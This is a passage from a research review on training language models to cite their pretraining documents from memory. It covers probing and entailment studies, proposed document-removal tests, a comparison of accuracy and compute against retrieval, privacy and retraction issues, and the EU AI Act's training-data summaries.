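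Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment model, the usual tool for judging whether a passage supports an answer, could identify the answers that came from memory. It did no better than chance, and three other entailment models were no more useful. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer.

That explanation makes sense for ordinary passages but doesn't fit this experiment well. The researchers had removed the old value from every passage, so the cited passages couldn't support the answers from memory, and a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result therefore shows that these checkers miss changed dates and numbers. Even without this result, there is a case against using support as evidence of origin, because a correct answer from memory will normally agree with an unedited passage.

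Knowing a fact beforehand also doesn't prove that the model used its memory. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5 7B could give the original value without any passages, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. Similarly, a model that already knew a Wikipedia fact might still have come to rely partly on the labelled article it saw later, so prior knowledge leaves the fact's origin uncertain.

### How a model produces a citation

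Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to see what makes it add a citation. They gave the model a question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, copied parts of its activity from one run into the other, and measured whether it became more likely to open a citation bracket.

The citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The network's activity at the point where the model wrote the answer was not among the strongest influences. Strengthening the relevant parts of the network restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the accuracy of the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes.

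The experiment mainly tested whether the model cites a single document in its prompt, not how it chooses among thousands of titles from memory. But the model could use a similar shortcut when it cites from memory. Huang and colleagues describe "title lure" errors, in which the cited title fits the topic but its document doesn't support the answer. We would expect such errors if the model used this kind of shortcut.

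In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) tried to detect directly whether an answer came from a model's memory or from the text it was given. They first tested which names from Wikipedia passages the model could recall. They then deleted those names from the passages, so that the model had to use its memory, and left in the names it couldn't recall, so that it had to read them. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity told the two cases apart with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68.

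These classifiers may partly detect whether the answer is in the passage, because that also separates the two groups. When Brink and colleagues put the right answer into an unrelated passage, a simple classifier's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex one's fell to 0.54. When both the passage and the model's memory contained the answer, the classifier attributed it to the passage in 87.1% of cases, but nobody knows how many of those attributions were correct.

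*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used the difference in a model's internal activity with and without a passage in its prompt to predict whether the passage had been in the pretraining data. AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. The seen passages were from before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018, so the method may partly be detecting a passage's age. Its performance also collapsed on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues say their method doesn't establish which source the model used for a particular answer, since a model can have read a passage in training and still use the copy in its prompt.

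Neither method would solve the problem for internal citations. Those answers all come from memory, so a classifier that distinguishes memory from the prompt would label them all the same way. We would need a classifier that distinguishes between training documents.

### Tests that could settle the question

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the cited document and see whether the answer changes. Many facts appear in several documents, so a fair test also needs a comparison that removes a different document stating the same fact. If citations identify where the knowledge came from, removing the cited document should have the larger effect on average.

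We could also place one fact in two documents, or change which title belongs to which document. These are the results we might expect:

| Test | If citations track the origin | If the model looks up a title that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited document, or another one with the same fact | Removing the cited document changes more answers | Both removals change about as many answers |
| Put one fact in documents A and B, with far more training on A but a more fitting title on B | The model mostly cites A | The model mostly cites B |
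| Swap the titles of A and B, retrain the model on half of their facts, and ask about the other half | The new titles carry over to the remaining facts | The remaining facts keep their old titles |

The title swap tests whether the model has a shared record of the facts it learned from the same document. If it does, retraining it to cite a new title for some of those facts should also change the title it cites for the rest. If each fact has its own link to a title, the rest should stay mostly unchanged. A positive result would show that the model groups facts by their source, but we would still need the removal test to show that the source caused a particular answer.

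Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report any of these tests. The comparison with a model that never saw the corpus can't show whether the cited document mattered more than the others, because that model lacks all of them. In earlier work on quotation, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted passages and retrained models from scratch, but those models weren't trained to cite.

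The BioCite experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues copied facts into several documents comes closest to the two-document test. The copying improved the answers but not the citations. They don't report whether the model more often cited the document it had learned most from, and they didn't vary how much the model was trained on each copy.

Their test with random numbers, which is related to the title swap, showed that a model can learn names that have nothing to do with a document's content. If a developer accidentally put the wrong number on a document, the model would presumably learn to cite that number. So even a citation that tracks the origin perfectly can be only as accurate as the labels in the training data.

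Removal tests take a lot of computing but are feasible on a small scale. The longest training run by Huang and colleagues took 320 hours on H200 chips, and the shortest run with the same 7-billion-parameter model took 43. Researchers could leave out a random half of the corpus in each run and test thousands of facts at once, rather than do a separate run for every document. If a fact appears in three documents, each run would have a one in eight chance of removing all three, so the experiment would also measure their joint effect.

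Anyone removing a document from the training data would also have to remove the questions generated about it. This is difficult when a question combines several documents, because deleting it would also reduce the model's training on documents that are supposed to stay.

The invented articles in *DataDignity* would be useful for this. Its corpus contains 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles, along with paraphrases that count as the same source, so researchers would know which texts to delete together. It also includes "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but omit or change the facts needed for the answer. A citation to one of these would suggest that the model chose the title by topic.

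*DataDignity* tests whether separate programs can find the supporting article after nine models have trained on the corpus, and treats causal influence as a different question. Its best method placed a correct source in the top ten 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for the strongest ordinary search method. Finding the source from outside the model is therefore also difficult, even with a complete list of candidates.

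For real text, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) provides a Wikipedia corpus of 3.6 billion tokens and 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on it. Labels throughout the corpus mark mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect mentions, so a search for "Buffalo Bills" can find a passage that only says "the team". Without these labels, a removal test might leave that passage in.

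Gottesman and colleagues also saved about 4,000 intermediate versions of the models and recorded which text each training step used, so researchers can compare versions from shortly before and after a model was trained on text about an entity, without retraining it from scratch. These models don't cite their sources, so researchers would first have to train them to do so. The models also correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions on one factual test, which would leave relatively few correct answers to study.

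## When is citing from memory better than looking the source up?

Citing from memory is better mainly when search is unavailable or returns poor results. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a model given good search results answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as one that relied on memory. Citing from memory also takes less computing per question, but the developer has to pay for training up front and retrain the model whenever the documents change.

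### Good and poor search results

Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional documents. The memory-only system was their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after active indexing, which trains it on generated questions and answers that name each document. The search-only system had three worked examples and five retrieved documents in its prompt. They tested good retrieval by taking all five documents from a dense method, which compares texts by meaning, and poor retrieval by taking about four of the five from BM25, a standard keyword search that did worse on this corpus.

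They also built two systems that combine search and memory. One, the joint system, is the actively indexed model trained further with retrieved documents in its prompt. Each training question appears twice with the same correct answer, once with documents from each search method, so the model practises answering both when the documents help and when they don't. It did better when it first assessed whether the documents were sufficient.

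The fallback system tries ordinary search first. Its prompt lets the model abstain if the documents look insufficient, and the question goes to the joint system only if the model abstains.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The ideal chooser is a hypothetical system that always picks the better of the search-only and memory-only answers.

| System | Good retrieval | Poor retrieval |
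|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Search only | 62.2 | 19.8 |
| Joint | 59.2 | 36.1 |
| Fallback | 62.5 | 32.9 |
| Ideal chooser | 70.5 | 41.8 |

With good retrieval, adding memory hardly helped. The fallback system beat search alone by 0.3 percentage points, or three of the 1,000 test questions, and the joint system did worse than search alone. With poor retrieval, the joint system did best, but beat memory alone by only about four points.

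The gap to the ideal chooser comes from questions that only one of the two sources got right:

| Questions | Share of all questions | Joint: correct | Fallback: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good retrieval, only search right | 38.6% | 75.6% | 99.5% |
| Good retrieval, only memory right | 8.3% | 51.8% | 6.0% |
| Poor retrieval, only search right | 9.9% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| Poor retrieval, only memory right | 22.0% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

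The fallback system nearly always relied on good search results, even when they led to a wrong answer. This is probably because the model abstains only if it detects a problem, and a document on the right subject may look sufficient even if it lacks the answer. The joint system used its memory more often, but when retrieval was good, it gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the questions that search alone had answered correctly.

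A joint system could still score higher than the ideal chooser. With poor retrieval, the joint system scored 24.5% on the questions where search and memory were both right or both wrong, while either source alone scored 14.5%. It must have correctly answered some questions that both got wrong, perhaps by combining partial evidence. If it had also chosen the right source whenever the two disagreed, it would have scored about 49% overall.

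Poor documents may be worse than none. The version of Qwen that had learned only the citation format scored 24.2% on RepliQA without seeing any documents, which is higher than search alone did with poor retrieval. This comparison is rough because the two systems had different training and prompts.

All of the RepliQA documents were in the memory model's training data, so the test leaves out documents published after training, where search has its biggest advantage. The test also used a fairly small model. Larger models cite more accurately after active indexing, but they may also make better use of retrieved documents, so we can't tell from this test which approach would gain more from a larger model.

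### Training once or searching every time

Active indexing added 2.75 billion generated tokens to a corpus of 390 million, and the training took 320 H200 GPU hours. Huang and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it only has to be done once. They estimate that retrieval uses about 130 times as many input tokens per question as citing from memory, because the model also has to read the documents.

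We can estimate how many questions it would take to recover the cost of training. The model processed about 9 billion tokens over three passes. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computing as reading one, so this was equivalent to reading 27 billion tokens. If a question has 25 tokens, the version with documents has about 3,250, and answering from memory saves some 3,200 tokens each time. The training would pay for itself after

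$$\frac{27{,}000{,}000{,}000}{3{,}200} \approx 8 \text{ million questions.}$$

This number leaves out the compute needed to generate the practice text, which would raise it, and the compute needed to run the search, which would lower it. Model size makes no difference, since a larger model increases the compute for both training and reading by about the same factor.

Pretraining corpora are thousands of times larger than this one. At the same ratio, the costs would be:

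| Corpus | Generated tokens | GPU hours for a 7B model | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 million tokens | 2.75 billion | 320 | 8 million |
| 1 trillion tokens | 7 trillion | 820,000 | 22 billion |

With 1,000 chips, the larger run would take 34 days, and another model would first have to write 7 trillion tokens of questions and answers. A service with a billion questions a day could recover the training cost in about three weeks, but a company with a million a day would need about 60 years. Nobody knows whether seven generated tokens per original token would still be enough with so many more documents to tell apart.

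Labeling only trusted sources, as Khalifa and colleagues propose, would take much less compute. The Wikipedia corpus that Gottesman and colleagues prepared has 3.6 billion tokens, so labeling it at the same ratio would take 25 billion generated tokens and about 3,000 GPU hours.

Both combined systems still require retrieval, because the joint system uses retrieved documents for every question and the fallback system always searches first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a future system could cite from memory when its confidence is high and search only when it is low. That would take less computation, but the model's confidence would have to match its ability to answer correctly. GPT-5 often responded that it did not know facts that it then picked correctly, which would lead to unnecessary searches. Overconfidence would be worse, because the user would get a wrong answer from memory that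 a search might have prevented.

### Documents that change or disappear

If a web page changes, a developer can add the new version to the search index, and the next answer can use it. A model that cites from memory needs more training on the new version and on new questions about it. Even then, it may accept the old version as correct, as Davidson and colleagues found with updated facts.

When a model cites sources by title, readers may not notice that a source has changed since the training data was collected. Huang and colleagues took their Wikipedia articles from a snapshot dated 1 August 2019. Their model's citation of *Jack Arnold (director)* refers to the article as it stood on that day, but a reader who looks up the title will find the current text, which may no longer contain the claim. Including the date in the identifier would at least show readers which version to look for.

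Withdrawn documents are harder to deal with. If a journal retracts a paper, a search engine can stop returning it. The developer of a citing model can delete the title from the list that constrained decoding allows, but the retracted finding remains in the model's weights. The model might still state the finding and attribute it to a different paper, because it can output only the remaining titles. The reader then couldn't discover the retraction from the citation.

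Keeping the knowledge in a separate, smaller model might take less compute. *MeMo* (2026) trains such a model on questions and answers about a corpus, so that it can answer from memory. In one example, the smaller model has 1.5 billion parameters and the main model has 32 billion. If a model like this also learned to cite, the developer could update it without retraining the main model. But smaller models cited less accurately in tests by Huang and colleagues.

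### Private documents

Huang and colleagues warn that training a model to cite makes it more likely to output memorised text, some of which may be private or proprietary. The identifier can also reveal confidential information. If a company's model cited a document called *Settlement with a Former Employee* (an invented example), the reader would learn that the settlement exists, even if the answer included none of its terms.

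A company's search tool can check a user's permissions before it puts a document in the prompt, but a model's weights are the same for every user. The developer could restrict which titles the model may output for each user, but the model could still reveal the contents of the hidden documents.

Huang and colleagues list several possible protections but did not test them. One is to replace titles with hashed identifiers, codes computed from the title that don't reveal it. This would probably make citations much less accurate, since their model learned numerical identifiers far less well than titles. Another is differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can influence the model. That seems hard to combine with citation, because a model can cite a document only if it has learned something specific to that document. Developers could also leave sensitive documents out of the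 training data, which is the safest option, but then the model can't use them at all.

Search can also expose information if the system sends users' questions to an outside search engine. A model that answers from memory avoids this.

### What the EU requires

Huang and colleagues argue that citing training data fits regulators' growing emphasis on transparency, and they point to the EU's AI Act. The Act requires disclosure of training data, but in a separate document rather than in the model's answers.

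According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The provider is the company or organisation that places the model on the EU market. Providers of open-source models have this duty too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

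| Type of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text | Whether it has under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and, if available, a link |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or another type |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers used, the collection period, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
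| User data | Whether the provider used any, and which products or services it came from |
| AI-generated data | The models that generated it |

Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also describe how they respect copyright holders' opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The summary doesn't have to name individual works, because the Act calls for one that is comprehensive but not technically detailed, and the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. The notice recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a website that isn't on the list. The AI Office, which enforces the rule, doesn't check whether a provider used a particular work. The mandatory part of the summary doesn't cover documents that a search step retrieves while the model is running, unless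 the model learns from them.

A provider can therefore comply by publishing an adequate summary even if its model never cites anything, and it would still need to publish one if the model cited its training data perfectly. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and they need to know what the provider collected even if no user asks a question that leads the model to cite it.

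The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that trains a model further on new data that affects the summary must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

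Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a Microsoft file that resembled one. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that two of them helped build, has since recorded 80, but it also lists 46 models without a summary that appear to need one. It gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

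The summaries also leave out details that the template asks for. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, and many said they used Common Crawl without saying which version. Providers rarely explained what they do when someone has a public data source taken down.

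### Models that people can use

No deployed product or openly released model appears to have been trained to cite its pretraining documents from memory in the way described here. Khalifa et al. and Huang et al. released their code and data, so other researchers can train such models. Meta's Galactica is an earlier related model, but it learned only to predict authors' citations.

The test results suggest that a company with a good search system would gain little accuracy from adding citation from memory, and it would have to retrain the model to keep the citations current. Companies may also be reluctant to release a model that names individual training documents when their public summaries of training data don't even name the websites.
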